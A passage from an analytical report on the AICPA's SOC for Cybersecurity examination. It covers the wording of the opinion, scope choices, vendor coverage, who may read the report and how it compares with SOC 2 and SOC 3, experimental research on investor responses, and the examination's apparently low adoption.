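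According to login records, nobody used the account after the administrator left. But the practitioner is judging the control, and an account left open is a weakness even if nobody uses it. The practitioner could sensibly check every departure of someone with similar powers instead of relying on the sample. Suppose there were 14. If the other 13 accounts closed on time and the monthly comparison failed only once, the practitioner might conclude that the deviations don't prevent the controls as a whole from achieving the retailer's objectives. If five of the 14 stayed open for weeks, a favorable opinion on the controls would be hard to defend.

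### What the wording of the opinion means

The AICPA's *Illustrative Accountant's Report in the Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination* is a nonauthoritative model for the practitioner's report, but it is useful for learning how much each phrase covers.

The report is addressed to the management of "ABC Entity", which hired the firm. The practitioner begins by stating that it has "examined" the accompanying description. An informed reader will understand from "examined" that this is an examination with reasonable assurance, rather than a lighter review. The word "accompanying" ties the opinion to one document, which the practitioner identifies by title, so the opinion does not cover any bolder claim ABC Entity makes on its website.

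The model then gives the period, "throughout the period" from one date to another. A report for calendar year 2025 is evidence about 2025, so someone reading it in September 2026 is relying on the company to have kept its controls effective for the eight months since.

In the second sentence of the model report, the practitioner states that they have examined the effectiveness of the controls "to achieve the entity's cybersecurity objectives based on the control criteria". This phrase ties "effective" to the objectives that management chose. The model report then has blanks where the practitioner names the description criteria and the control criteria.

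Reports on internal control usually include a paragraph on inherent limitations. People make mistakes, and insiders can get around controls. In cybersecurity, the limitations also include flaws that manufacturers left in their products, failures at vendors, and skilled, persistent attackers. Controls that worked during the period may stop working afterwards as conditions change. The paragraph discourages readers from treating the opinion as a guarantee, but it doesn't excuse poor testing by the accountant.

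The opinion has two parts, one on the description and one on the controls. An unmodified, or favorable, opinion means that the practitioner found the description in line with its criteria and the controls effective "in all material respects". That phrase allows for errors and deviations that the practitioner considers too small to change readers' decisions, such as the shop assistant's late removal.

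A report can, at least in principle, contain both a favorable opinion on the controls and a serious incident, even though management discloses an incident under DC6 only if it significantly impaired the company's achievement of its objectives. This could happen if thieves used a flaw in the payment software that the vendor didn't know about, or if staff discovered a theft during the period the report covers that had happened before that period. If the thieves used a flaw that the retailer had left unrepaired for eight months, the practitioner would have much more trouble calling the controls effective.

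### The design-only report

The AICPA's *Illustrative Accountant’s Report in a Cybersecurity Risk Management Examination* is the model for a report that covers only the design of the controls, as of a single date. It differs from the full model in only two places, replacing "throughout the period" with "as of" one date and "the effectiveness of the controls" with "the suitability of the design of controls implemented within that program".

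The retailer might want this option just after it merges its competitor's network with its own, when the new controls have no track record to test. The practitioner could conclude that closing accounts within 24 hours is a sensible control and that the retailer had put it in place by 31 December. But the practitioner would not test a sample of 60 departures, and nobody would learn about the administrator. A design-only report is therefore much weaker evidence, though at a glance it looks like the full one. Readers can recognize it by the words "suitability of the design".

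### Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and scope limitations

A practitioner who finds a material problem modifies the opinion, making it qualified if the problem is contained and adverse if it is pervasive. In a qualified opinion, the practitioner concludes that the description or the controls meet the criteria except for a particular matter. The retailer might receive one if its controls were effective everywhere except in the shops of the competitor it bought. In an adverse opinion, the practitioner concludes that the description or the controls as a whole do not meet the criteria, for instance because administrators across the company shared passwords and nobody reviewed what they did.

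The description and the controls receive separate opinions, so one opinion can be modified without the other. If the retailer's description fully discloses the shared passwords, the practitioner could still give a favorable opinion on the description alongside the adverse opinion on the controls. A reader who read only the first opinion would get the wrong impression of the controls.

A scope limitation means the practitioner couldn't get enough evidence, not that they found a problem. Suppose the company that hosts the retailer's website refuses to provide its access records and the practitioner has no other way to check access. The practitioner might qualify the opinion for that part of the program. If the missing evidence could affect most of the conclusions, the practitioner disclaims an opinion, meaning they decline to give one. A disclaimer doesn't mean that the controls failed, but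 it leaves the reader with no independent assurance that they worked.

When practitioners modify an opinion, they explain why in the report, which gives readers some information about particular weaknesses. Although anyone may read the report, management decides whether to publish it and has little reason to post an adverse opinion on its own website.

### The tests stay in the practitioner's files

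When the opinion is favorable, the public learns nothing about the tests. The AICPA's model report for XYZ Manufacturing has no section for tests or their results. In the worked example, readers would not find out that the practitioner sampled 60 departures, that two removals were late, or that one of the late removals involved an administrator's account.

A customer reading a type 2 SOC 2 report on the same control would see the test and both deviations. A SOC for Cybersecurity report is closer to a SOC 3 report in what it reveals about testing, though it describes the program more fully.

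This omission makes it harder for readers to compare companies. A retailer with no deviations and one with two that the practitioner judged immaterial can receive the same opinion in the same words. Readers also can't check whether the practitioner set a lenient limit or tested 25 departures instead of 60. There are reasonable grounds for the omission, since a public list of failed controls would help attackers, and readers with no training in auditing might make too much of a single late removal. But it means the public has to trust the practitioner's judgment about how much to test and which deviations are material.

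### The 2026 drafts

The draft of the Trust Services Criteria that the AICPA issued in late October 2026 appears to propose the first change to the criteria themselves since 2017. According to EY (2022), the 2022 revision changed only the points of focus. The AICPA's conforming edits of March 2020 did not alter the criteria for SOC 2, SOC 3 or SOC for Cybersecurity either.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop those that organizations no longer need and add requirements in areas that deserve more attention. It would also add points of focus on AI, including governance, model monitoring, training data, prompt manipulation and data poisoning. Umesh's list does not include theft of a model's weights, which the existing criteria on access and confidentiality would have to cover. Because these additions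 are points of focus, a practitioner would not have to assess each one. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, and firms could adopt them early.

It is unclear whether the new criteria will be intended for SOC for Cybersecurity. The 2017 criteria expressly provide for it, but the proposed name for the new ones is the "2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria". KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a webcast held ahead of the changes, anticipated criteria "designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 engagements". Neither KPMG nor Umesh mentions the cybersecurity examination.

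These clues are secondhand, and a document's name is weak evidence of its scope, but they make it less safe to assume that a revision of the Trust Services Criteria will automatically apply to SOC for Cybersecurity. A separate set for SOC 2 would address PwC's earlier concern that people might confuse the two engagements. But unless the AICPA also wrote new criteria for cybersecurity programs, practitioners would have to keep using the 2017 set or justify the new one as "other suitable criteria". If they kept the 2017 set, an AI developer's public report might rest on older criteria than its SOC 2 report, without the new points of focus on AI.

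The November 2026 draft that O'Bannon reported covers only SOC 2 descriptions, so it would not directly change what companies disclose about their cybersecurity programs. The proposed attestation standards are more certain to affect SOC for Cybersecurity because they are general rules. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes layered standards in which AT-C section 105 applies to every attestation engagement, section 205 applies to examinations of a responsible party's assertion, and further sections add rules for particular subjects, such as compliance with laws. Cybersecurity has no section of its own, so practitioners work from 105 and 205, both of which the February 2026 draft would revise. The AICPA (2026) named cybersecurity among the areas where clients increasingly ask for assurance, but the proposal's only new subject sections are about sustainability.

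The draft's main change for an examination would be closer alignment with the rules for auditing financial statements. GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, agreed that the draft appropriately aligns the two sets of requirements for reasonable assurance. It also urged the AICPA to plan how to update the examination requirements when the audit rules change, since the two would otherwise diverge again. But GAO thought the draft's wording could confuse government auditors about when they may withdraw from an engagement, because a practitioner who should withdraw would do so "when practicable" instead of when the law allows it.

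If the AICPA adopts the standards, they will apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, about eighteen months after the proposed start of the new Trust Services Criteria. An examination that begins in 2028 could therefore use the new criteria with the current rules for gathering evidence, unless the practitioner adopts the revised standards early.

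## How much of the organization does "entity-wide" cover?

By default, SOC for Cybersecurity covers the entire cybersecurity risk management program across the whole organization, whatever its type. In the practitioners' guide, the AICPA uses "board members" to include the trustees of a not-for-profit, the commissioners of a government body and the owner of a small business.

For the shoe retailer, the default scope includes the shops, the website, the head office, the designers' computers and the payroll records. It also includes the competitor the retailer bought in June, even though the two networks are still separate. The scope covers an equally wide range of threats. Rod Smith, a partner at the accounting firm EisnerAmper, belonged to the working group that developed the examination. In the firm's 2020 webinar, *An Introduction to "SOC for Cybersecurity"*, he recalled that the group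 began with outside attacks and then added internal risks, until the subject was "pretty much everything, all things related to information security".

A SOC 2 examination covers the system a company uses to provide a particular service. If a software company runs a booking system for hotels, its SOC 2 report covers the system's servers and code, the engineers who maintain it, the procedures they follow and the hotels' data. The company's office email, personnel files and unreleased product code fall outside the report, except where they affect the booking system. If an intruder copied the unreleased product, the hotels would lose nothing, and the SOC 2 report might well not mention the theft. An entity-wide examination would include the controls that should have stopped it.

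### Narrowing the scope

The AICPA's comparison table allows management to narrow that default to a single system, business unit or function, and sets no minimum size. Smith also mentioned geography, and Baker Tilly gave services and products as examples. The retailer could therefore commission an examination of only its website, its shops in one country or its payroll department.

A company can have sensible reasons to limit the examination to part of its organization. A group that owns a bank and a chain of restaurants might need outside assurance only about the bank, and a retailer that has just bought a competitor might want to leave it out until the two networks are merged. But leaving out the weakest part is also an easy way to get a favorable opinion, and a company that has had a readiness assessment knows which part is weakest.

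The AICPA's guide treats an examination of "only a portion" of the program as a separate case. Management's description has to match the portion being examined. If only the website is examined, management describes the website's risks, objectives and controls, and the practitioner evaluates that description and those controls.

The title also matters because it identifies the description that the opinion covers. If the report covered only one website, a title such as "ABC Entity's Cybersecurity Risk Management Program" would mislead readers, and the practitioner would have good grounds to insist that the title name the website.

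A careful reader of the title and first few pages should then notice the narrower scope, but could still miss it. Neither of the model accountant's reports in the AICPA's guide is for an examination of only part of a program, so a firm has to adapt the wording. A company can also truthfully announce that it has completed a SOC for Cybersecurity examination without mentioning the scope. Many people would assume the examination covered everything, since the AICPA's *SOC 2 and SOC for Cybersecurity* (2018) advertised an "independent, entity-wide assessment".

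Narrowing the scope can also remove information that would help readers notice the narrowing. Under DC1, the criterion on the nature of the business, the retailer would normally explain how important each of its businesses is. If management describes only the website, readers may not learn that it brings in a third of the revenue and that the report leaves out the shops that bring in the rest. Management could also omit past incidents, such as a theft of card numbers from the shops' payment terminals, by arguing that they didn't impair any objective within the scope. The practitioner might object that the omission would mislead readers, but readers can't count on that.

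Examining one part of a company in isolation is also hard, because that part often depends on controls that other parts run. The people who run the retailer's website may log in through the same directory as everyone else, and an administrator at head office may be able to reset their passwords. The controls over the directory and password resets protect the website, so the practitioner has to test them even though the website team doesn't run them.

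### Vendors and cloud providers

A company that uses SOC 2 has two ways to deal with a vendor whose work affects its service. Under the inclusive method, the vendor's controls go into the description and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the description leaves them out, and a customer who cares about them has to get the vendor's own report. The hotel-booking company could carve out its cloud provider.

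SOC for Cybersecurity has no carve-out method. The AICPA makes management responsible for every control in its program, including those a third party performs, and the description has to address them all. If a contractor monitors the retailer's network overnight, the retailer is as responsible for that work as if its own staff did it. A carve-out would leave a gap that most readers of a public report couldn't fill. A customer with a SOC 2 report can usually ask the cloud provider for its report too, but an investor generally can't.

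Evidence about vendors' work is hard to get. Smith described an approach in which the practitioner assesses the client's program for managing vendor risk and, where a vendor's work is risky enough, management and the practitioner also get evidence from the vendor. He agreed that nobody could do a good job of giving an opinion on the subject with the vendors left out, but said he had never been comfortable with the result. He thought the group hadn't addressed how practitioners would actually get assurance over the vendors' work, and he called the outcome "a bit of an unholy compromise". His criticism deserves weight because he helped design the examination and was presenting it to potential clients when he made it.

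The audit firm Schellman makes the task sound easier in *SOC for Cyber*, its guide for clients. Schellman writes that the practitioner must judge whether the company monitors its vendors effectively, but need not visit the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. It compares this with ISO 27001, under which the auditor confirms that the organization has processes for managing its suppliers.

Smith described an opinion that extends to the vendors, while Schellman's explanation focuses on how well the company supervises them. The difference matters because a company can supervise a vendor diligently and still be harmed by a failure the vendor concealed. The AICPA holds management responsible for the vendor's controls themselves, which seems closer to Smith's reading, but in practice the supervision is often most of what a practitioner can test.

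The large cloud provider that hosts the retailer's website, for example, is unlikely to let every customer send auditors into its data centers, but it will probably have a type 2 SOC 2 report that the retailer can get as a customer. The practitioner can check whether that report covers the services the retailer uses and what failures the provider's auditor found. *Cybersecurity Attestation*, an unsigned guide for small businesses and a weak source, suggests that the practitioner might also assess how the client evaluates and acts on such reports. That is sensible, because getting the report does little to monitor the provider if the retailer doesn't read it.

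The provider's report would still leave gaps. If the report's period ends on 30 September and the retailer's ends on 31 December, the report contains no evidence about the last three months. The provider may give its customers a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but that letter isn't independent evidence. The report may also carve out the provider's own vendors. And the provider leaves many settings to its customers, such as who can log in to the rented servers and whether the public can open the stored files. The practitioner can test those settings directly because they are in the retailer's account.

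A small vendor may have no SOC 2 report. The contractor that watches the retailer's network overnight might let the practitioner test its work, especially if its contract gives the retailer a right to audit. If the contractor refuses and there is no other good evidence, the practitioner may have to qualify the opinion or disclaim one. In a SOC 2 examination, a carve-out might have avoided the problem.

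Management could replace the contractor or do the work itself, but neither would supply evidence for the months already past. Before the examination starts, management could also choose a different scope. It can't leave the cloud provider out of a report on the website, but it can commission a report on the shops alone. That report would avoid the difficult vendor but give no opinion on the website.

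### An examination of one type of information

Practitioners can use the Trust Services Criteria to evaluate the controls over a particular type of information, as well as those of an entity, division or function. A company that chose them as its control criteria could therefore propose an examination of how it protects a single asset, provided that the title and description made this limit clear.

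The retailer might do this for its unreleased shoe designs. Management would first find every place where the designs exist. Besides the designers' computers, these could include a shared drive, backups, old emails and the systems of the factory that makes the samples. The examination would cover all of these places, while an examination of the design department might cover only the department's own computers. An AI developer could set the scope the same way for its model weights.

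If the examination covered a single asset, management could write much more specific objectives. It might aim to let only 40 named people open a design before its launch, and to detect within an hour anyone copying designs in bulk. The practitioner could then compare the access records with the list of names, check who approved each one, and see whether a test bulk copy set off the alert. Administrators would need extra attention because they may be able to open the files without being on the list. Company-wide arrangements, such as background checks and board oversight, would matter only as far as they affected the designs. The practitioner would give an opinion on whether the controls achieved management's objectives.

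How much of the organization the examination covers depends heavily on management's list of places where information is kept. If a designer keeps copies on a home computer without anyone else knowing, an examination that starts from the list may never reach them. The practitioner should therefore also look for copies in places that aren't on the list.

An intruder could also reach the designs through a system that doesn't store them. Someone might trick a payroll clerk into opening a malicious email, use the clerk's computer to steal an administrator's password, and then copy the shared drive. The controls that separate the payroll system from the shared drive would therefore be among the most important to test in an examination of shoe designs.

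### Is a wider scope better?

Routes like the one through the payroll clerk are the best argument for an entity-wide examination. Separate examinations of the website and the design department could both end in favorable opinions without covering the office network that connects them. An entity-wide examination should include that network, along with systems that nobody would have thought to examine separately, such as an old test server. It also prevents management from limiting the examination to the parts of the organization that make its security look good.

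A wide scope gives the practitioner more to test. Smith cited the breadth of the work as one reason the report has no list of tests, because testing every control each time would be impractical. He also thought a specialist consultancy could review a particular area in more technical depth.

Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose an entity-wide examination of the retailer tests 300 controls in 1,200 hours, an average of four hours each. If 30 of those controls protect the designs, they get 120 hours. An examination of the designs alone might spend 600 hours on the same 30 controls, or 20 hours each, which is five times the testing for the designs in half the total hours.

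But practitioners don't divide their time evenly. According to the AICPA's guide, the attestation standards require them to choose the nature, timing and extent of their procedures in response to the assessed risks of material misstatement. A practitioner who decides that the designs are the retailer's most sensitive information could spend far more than 120 hours on them. Whether a wide examination neglects a critical asset therefore depends mainly on the risk assessment.

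Even if management lists the designs under DC2, the card numbers would probably get more of the testing, because their theft would hurt customers and anger the banks.

Materiality could also let failures in protecting the designs go unreported. Suppose staff are meant to review every quarter who can open the designs, but they skipped two of the year's four reviews. In an examination of the designs alone, this would be a serious failure in a central control, and the practitioner might well qualify the opinion. In an entity-wide examination, the practitioner judges whether the controls achieved the whole retailer's objectives. The same failure would affect one control out of 300, and the opinion could stay favorable without mentioning it.

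Smith said that the auditor's opinion in a SOC 2 examination covers the achievement of every criterion, while the cybersecurity opinion is "kind of a blanket assertion" that the controls were effective. An auditor can probably reach that general conclusion more easily despite a weakness in one area.

A practitioner might judge the two skipped reviews material even in an entity-wide examination if losing the designs could ruin the retailer, because materiality depends on more than the number of controls that failed. This reasoning is easiest to apply when one asset plainly matters more than the rest, and harder when a company has five important assets, each of which a different group of readers cares about most.

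Smith also thought the wide scope made a qualified opinion more likely, since it gives a company more ways to fall short. This is compatible with the worry about neglected assets, because a practitioner who looks at the whole company is more likely to find a serious problem somewhere but may also be more forgiving of a modest weakness in any one place. Outsiders can't easily tell how often either happens.

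A company can combine the two approaches by commissioning both an entity-wide examination and a closer review of its most important asset. If the asset is part of a system that serves customers, the closer review could be a SOC 2 examination. Smith described a version called "SOC 2 plus", in which the auditor also tests controls from another security framework and lists the tests and results. This report would give customers the detail that the entity-wide report leaves out, but investors and the public would still see only the broader opinion.

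## Who may read the report, and does it change what they think?

The AICPA reserves SOC 2 reports for readers who already know the system. In its comparison of the examinations, the AICPA expects these readers to understand how the system interacts with customers and suppliers, which risks could stop the company from keeping its commitments, and how the controls address those risks.

The hotel-booking company shows why this knowledge matters. Its controls can keep intruders out of the booking system, but each hotel decides which receptionists get accounts and must close those accounts when the receptionists leave. A SOC 2 report normally lists the controls that the company relies on its customers to run, and a hotel manager can act on that list. A guest who found the report online might conclude from a favorable opinion that his details were safe at every hotel using the system, even one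 where receptionists share a password.

Readers of a SOC for Cybersecurity report do not have to account for controls of their own. Under the attestation standards, the practitioner must restrict a report's use if its criteria are suitable for only a few informed parties or available only to certain parties. Anyone can download the AICPA's criteria, so a report based on them is suitable for general use, meaning the practitioner does not limit it to specified readers.

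The practitioner may still decide to restrict a report. Suppose a bank will lend to the shoe retailer only after an examination against the bank's own unpublished security standard. Outsiders couldn't look up that standard, so the practitioner would have to limit the report to the retailer and the bank. The restriction appears in a separate paragraph of the accountant's report, so it's worth checking for one before quoting or relying on the report.

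Management can post a general-use report on its website, send it to one lender or keep it private, and it may have commercial reasons for keeping even a favorable report private. A reader who can't find a report therefore doesn't know whether the company had an examination.

### SOC 2, SOC 3 and SOC for Cybersecurity compared

SOC 3 is the AICPA's other public report on security. The auditor does much the same work as for SOC 2, but the published report contains only the auditor's opinion on the controls, management's assertion, and a short description of the system's boundaries and the company's main commitments to customers. The table compares SOC 3 with a type 2 SOC 2 report and a full SOC for Cybersecurity report.

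| | SOC 2 (type 2) | SOC 3 | SOC for Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A system that serves customers | A system that serves customers | The organization's cybersecurity risk management program |
| Scope | The chosen system, for security and any of the four other categories | The chosen system, for security and any of the four other categories | The whole organization, unless management narrows it; usually security, availability and confidentiality |
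| Length of description | Long, with details of the system and its controls | Short, with the system's boundaries and main commitments | In between: a narrative covering nineteen criteria |
| Tests and results shown | Yes | No | No |
| Incidents disclosed | Incidents that resulted from failed controls or significantly broke commitments | None required | Incidents from a twelve-month window that significantly impaired the objectives |
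| Permitted readers | The company and sufficiently informed customers, prospective customers, partners and regulators | Anyone | Anyone, unless the practitioner restricts the report |

The two public reports differ most in the row on incidents. If thieves copied guests' data from the booking system in March, the company could publish a SOC 3 report without describing the theft, although the security failure might lead the auditor to modify the opinion. In a SOC for Cybersecurity report, management would have to describe the theft if it significantly impaired the company's ability to meet its objectives.

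SOC 2 has a lower threshold for disclosing incidents in one respect. Its description criteria cover any incident that resulted from a badly designed or malfunctioning control, even if the company kept most of its commitments. A small theft through a broken control could therefore appear in the SOC 2 report but not in the SOC for Cybersecurity report.

### What readers give up for an open report

Anyone may read a SOC for Cybersecurity report, but it omits the tests of controls and their results. The AICPA's comparison of SOC reports doesn't directly explain this omission, but the reports it lists as including tests and results, type 2 SOC 1 and SOC 2, are both restricted to informed readers.

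This reasoning wrongly treats all outsiders as uninformed. A pension fund can hire security engineers, and an independent researcher may understand the retailer's network better than a hotel manager understands the booking system. The hotel manager can read the tests of the booking system because the hotel is a customer, but the pension fund and the researcher would have to ask the retailer for the tests of its network.

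The example of financial audits partly supports the AICPA's approach, because investors rely on auditors' opinions even though auditors don't publish a list of their tests. But a company's accounts contain figures that an analyst can compare with last year's or a competitor's. A security narrative contains few such figures, so the reader has to rely more on the opinion.

Since 2019, auditors of large US public companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", the hardest judgments in the audit and how they dealt with them. A cybersecurity practitioner could similarly explain that the network of the competitor the retailer had just acquired needed the most judgment, and that the practitioner's firm checked every departing administrator there. This middle course would tell readers something about the quality of the work without giving attackers a list of weaknesses. The AICPA's model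 report has no such section.

### Does assurance add to the company's own account?

Accounting researchers have tested whether ordinary investors respond to this kind of report. In most of the studies, "nonprofessional investors" (people who may own shares but don't invest for a living) rate an invented company.

In 2019, Frank, Grenier and Pyzoha ran one of the first experiments, with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants judged how attractive a company was as an investment. The eight groups differed in whether the company had disclosed an earlier cyberattack and in which assessments of its security controls they saw: none, management's own, an independent one, or both.

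*Implications of Enhanced Cybersecurity Risk Management Reporting and Independent Assurance* (Frank, Grenier and colleagues, 2023) summarizes results showing that a company with no disclosed attack became more attractive to investors when it described its security efforts, even without assurance, because investors had less reason to doubt the description. Assurance helped more when a company had disclosed an attack, because its own statements had become less reliable.

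An experiment at North Carolina State University also supports disclosure. Its 120 participants (Help Net Security, *Companies should disclose cybersecurity risk management efforts*) read about a fictional "Company A", and some also read briefly about its cybersecurity program. NC State University's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* reports that a breach at one company made others in the same field less attractive to investors, but companies that were open about their risk management fared significantly better. Robin Pennington, one of the researchers, recommended the AICPA's voluntary reporting guidelines on this basis. The result supports describing a program, but it isn't evidence for paying an accountant to examine it.

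*Talk too much?* (Cheng, Hsu and Wang, 2022) found a less encouraging result using the AICPA's own framework. Nonprofessional investors were less likely to invest in a breached company that disclosed a cybersecurity risk management report alone, and adding an independent assurance report did not offset the damage from the breach. Possibly a careful account of a company's defenses looks worse after attackers have got through them.

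In both sets of results, a breached company gains little by vouching for itself, but the results differ on whether an accountant can help. *Investors' Judgment and Decisions after a Cybersecurity Breach* (Navarro and Sutton, 2018) is useful here because participants in its experiment received a description of SOC for Cybersecurity.

### An experiment with a breached car-warranty company

Navarro and Sutton recruited 168 people on Mechanical Turk who had taken at least two accounting or finance classes and had experience reading financial statements. Participants valued the shares of "Aplus Auto Care", then read a press release announcing a data breach. They also read about the AICPA's initiative and what a SOC for Cybersecurity examination involves.

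All 168 participants learned that Aplus had a cybersecurity program with effective controls. In half of the conditions, they also learned that auditors had examined the program and given a clean opinion. In the other half, they learned that Aplus had not obtained assurance. This comparison isolates the auditors' contribution well because the company made the same claim about its controls in every condition. The researchers also varied whether such assurance was normal in the industry. Participants then valued the shares again and rated management's competence and trustworthiness, all on seven-point scales.

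Assurance led to higher valuations and a more favorable view of management. Of the variation that other factors left unexplained, assurance explained about 9% for valuations and 25% for management's credibility (partial eta squared of about 0.09 and 0.25, converted from the reported test statistics). Statistically, the higher valuation was explained entirely by management's improved credibility.

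Management also lost credibility if it had no assurance when other companies in its industry did. It gained some if it had assurance when others did not, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. A company that skips the examination therefore risks less credibility with investors if its competitors skip it too.

Participants also answered questions about why assurance might be valuable. Some saw it as a kind of insurance, because an audit shows that the company took care and the auditor can share the blame in a lawsuit. Among participants who held this view more strongly, the average valuation was 4.37 with assurance and 3.20 without. Among the rest, it was 4.15 with assurance and 3.93 without, a gap too small to count as a clear effect. Investors may therefore value an accountant's opinion partly because they could also sue the accountant, which has little to do with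 how well the controls work.

The participants rated accountants' experience, training and expertise in cybersecurity at 3.77 on average, slightly below the middle of the scale. Assurance still raised valuations among those more skeptical of accountants' skills. But when there was assurance, they valued the company at 4.02, compared with 4.51 among participants who thought better of those skills.

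The researchers later added 84 participants who read that Aplus had no cybersecurity program. Where the company's practice matched its industry's, participants rated management slightly more credible when it claimed to have an unexamined program (4.40 on average) than when there was no program (3.94). Their valuations of the company did not differ clearly.

### What happens when there has been no breach?

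Gauch and Quick, in *Assure or Insure Cyber Risk?* (2025), tested how investors respond when no breach has drawn their attention to security. They recruited 200 British shareholders through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and showed them an excerpt from the annual report of "BestProducts AG", an invented German online retailer. They varied whether the company had independent assurance of its cybersecurity and whether it had insurance against cyberattacks.

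Participants rated how attractive the shares were and how likely they were to buy them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a willingness-to-invest score from 1 to 7. The score was 4.20 for a company with neither assurance nor insurance, 4.98 with insurance alone, 5.24 with assurance alone and 5.61 with both. Overall, companies with assurance averaged 5.43 and those without it 4.59. Partial eta squared was 0.110 for assurance and 0.055 for insurance, which Gauch and Quick describe as medium-sized effects. The gap between assurance alone and insurance alone could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show which of the two appeals more to investors.

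These effects may be overestimated. The excerpt included a chart of the company's own estimate of its cyber risk, and the researchers prepared a version for each condition, so participants who read about the assurance also seem to have seen a lower estimate. In the researchers' analysis, assurance raised willingness to invest by lowering perceived risk, but the chart alone could have lowered perceived risk. The assurance was also based on ISO 27001, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the AICPA's examination.

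Many participants didn't take in the information. After excluding eight who had read implausibly fast, the researchers asked the other 192 whether the company had obtained assurance and whether it had bought insurance. Ninety-two got at least one answer wrong, and 72 were wrong about the assurance. The published figures come from the 100 who got both right, though the researchers say including everyone did not change the findings. When they ran the same experiment with business students, they found no significant effects.

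*Investors’ perceptions of the cybersecurity risk management reporting framework* (Yang, Lau and Gan, 2020) surveyed 194 nonprofessional investors on Mechanical Turk about the AICPA's framework. Those who saw more benefit in the framework said they were more likely to invest, as did those who were more aware of cybersecurity or had a higher opinion of the information available. But the survey did not compare investors who saw a report with investors who didn't. People who like the idea of a security report may already be keener to invest, so the finding doesn't establish that publishing one would attract investment.

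### Does it matter who does the work?

The independence rules let a company hire its financial auditor for the cybersecurity examination. Perols and Murthy tested how investors see this arrangement, using graduate business students in place of investors. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Cybersecurity Risk Management Examinations and Cybersecurity Incidents* summarizes the study. Using one firm for both jobs at first improved participants' view of the auditor's competence, since knowledge from one job could help with the other. After a cybersecurity incident, that benefit reversed. Participants worried more about the auditor's independence and audit quality, and they became less willing to invest.

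If the retailer uses the same firm, it is therefore gambling that it won't be attacked. An incident could also cast doubt on the retailer's accounts, even if the firm audited them well.

Gauch and Quick describe other studies of who provides the assurance and how thorough it is. In an experiment by Badawy (2021), Egyptian students were more willing to invest when one of the four largest accounting firms provided the assurance. Gauch and Quick's own follow-up compared an accounting firm with a German technical inspection body, and the 68 participants who passed the comprehension checks were about equally willing to invest with either provider (5.18 and 5.16). Perols (2023) found that students preferred more comprehensive assurance only after an incident.

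In 2022, Quick and Gauch tested how German bankers respond to assurance of a company's whole risk management system. Assurance made the bankers more likely to grant a loan and recommend the shares, but it didn't seem to matter who provided it or whether the level was limited or reasonable. If lenders and investors reward any assurance equally, companies have little reason to pay for reasonable assurance, the more demanding level.

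### What the experiments can tell us about real readers

Using an invented company lets researchers change one fact and hold everything else constant, so experiments can show that assurance caused a change in the ratings. It also makes assurance unusually prominent. Gauch and Quick's participants spent about six and a half minutes on the task, for 90 pence and a possible 30-pence bonus. An actual shareholder might never open the annual report, or might find the same sentence deep inside it and weigh it against years of news about the company. Since 72 of 192 participants were wrong about the assurance after reading a short excerpt, many shareholders would probably miss it.

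The participants also risked none of their own money. A rise from 4.59 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale suggests a better view of the company, but it can't be converted into a share price or an interest rate. Professional investors, who move much more money, might already know about a company's security from other sources, or might dismiss an accountant's opinion that doesn't describe the tests behind it. The study of German bankers is some evidence that professionals respond too, though it concerned risk management in general.

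Evidence from actual companies is less favorable to disclosure, at least in the US stock market. The University of Vaasa described a study of 3,440 US public companies' annual reports for 2024, the first full year in which the SEC required companies to describe their cybersecurity governance and risk management. The companies wrote substantially new material, but markets were "surprisingly indifferent". An accountant's opinion might have made a difference, since these disclosures didn't include one. Investors may also have already known most of what the companies disclosed.

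*Is Prevention Better Than Cure?*, an analysis of 1,912 breaches at public corporations, found that shares fell less after a breach if the company's earlier disclosures had emphasized preventing attacks, and more if they had emphasized limiting the damage. This suggests that investors do not ignore security disclosures, although they may pay attention to them only after a breach. It also gives management a reason to play down how the company would recover from an attack, even though that information is useful to readers and the AICPA's criteria require it.

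Navarro and Sutton recount that early studies of WebTrust, the accounting profession's seal for online shops, found that it made consumers more willing to buy. But a 2002 study found that such assurance helped only when consumers saw no disclosures about the shop's internal assurance and were less familiar with the product, and a 2009 study found no effect on trust or on the intention to buy. Investors are a different audience, but the positive results for cybersecurity assurance are also mostly early.

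Navarro and Sutton told participants that Aplus had a clean opinion but did not require them to read a full description and accountant's report. Gauch and Quick showed only an excerpt mentioning the assurance. These experiments therefore measured the response to the existence of an opinion, which would probably be much the same whether the examination covered the whole retailer or only its website. A favorable response does not show that readers of a published report would notice the narrower scope, a vague objective or the words "suitability of the design".

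## How many organizations have used it, and why so few?

There appears to be no public count of SOC for Cybersecurity examinations. Organizations don't have to register them or file the reports with anyone, and neither the AICPA nor any accounting firm seems to have published a survey of how many have been performed. The available evidence suggests the number is small, and the most telling evidence comes from a man who helped design the examination and wanted it to succeed.

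### Forecasts and sightings

In 2017 the Journal of Accountancy reported that three accounting firms, BDO, Crowe Horwath and LBMC, planned to offer the examination and expected companies to eventually adopt the framework widely. Mark Burnette of LBMC predicted a domino effect, in which each company that bought an examination would prompt its business partners to do the same. The security chief of BlackLine, which sells accounting software, told the magazine that his company would be interested in an independent attestation in addition to its SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports. Schellman's *SOC it to Cybersecurity* (2019) forecast "widespread adoption by early 2020".

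Asked in a March 2020 EisnerAmper webinar about the period a report would cover, Rod Smith said he had "not actually seen" a SOC for Cybersecurity report and asked listeners to tell him if they had. The AICPA had published its guide nearly three years earlier. Smith was well placed to have seen a report, since in 2017 he had worked at Crowe Horwath, one of the firms that planned to sell the examination. But he was one partner at one firm, and a client of another firm could have had an examination without his knowing. His remark is also more than six years old, and nobody of similar standing seems to have publicly updated it.

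Two web searches in December 2026 found nothing to contradict him. The first, for announcements of completed examinations, returned 18 results, all about SOC 1 or SOC 2. In one, the Center for Internet Security (2022), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, announced a completed SOC 2 type 2 examination of its membership services. The second, for published reports, returned 20 results, none of which was a SOC for Cybersecurity report. They included SOC 2 reports and IBM's SOC 3 report on its public cloud for May to October 2025.

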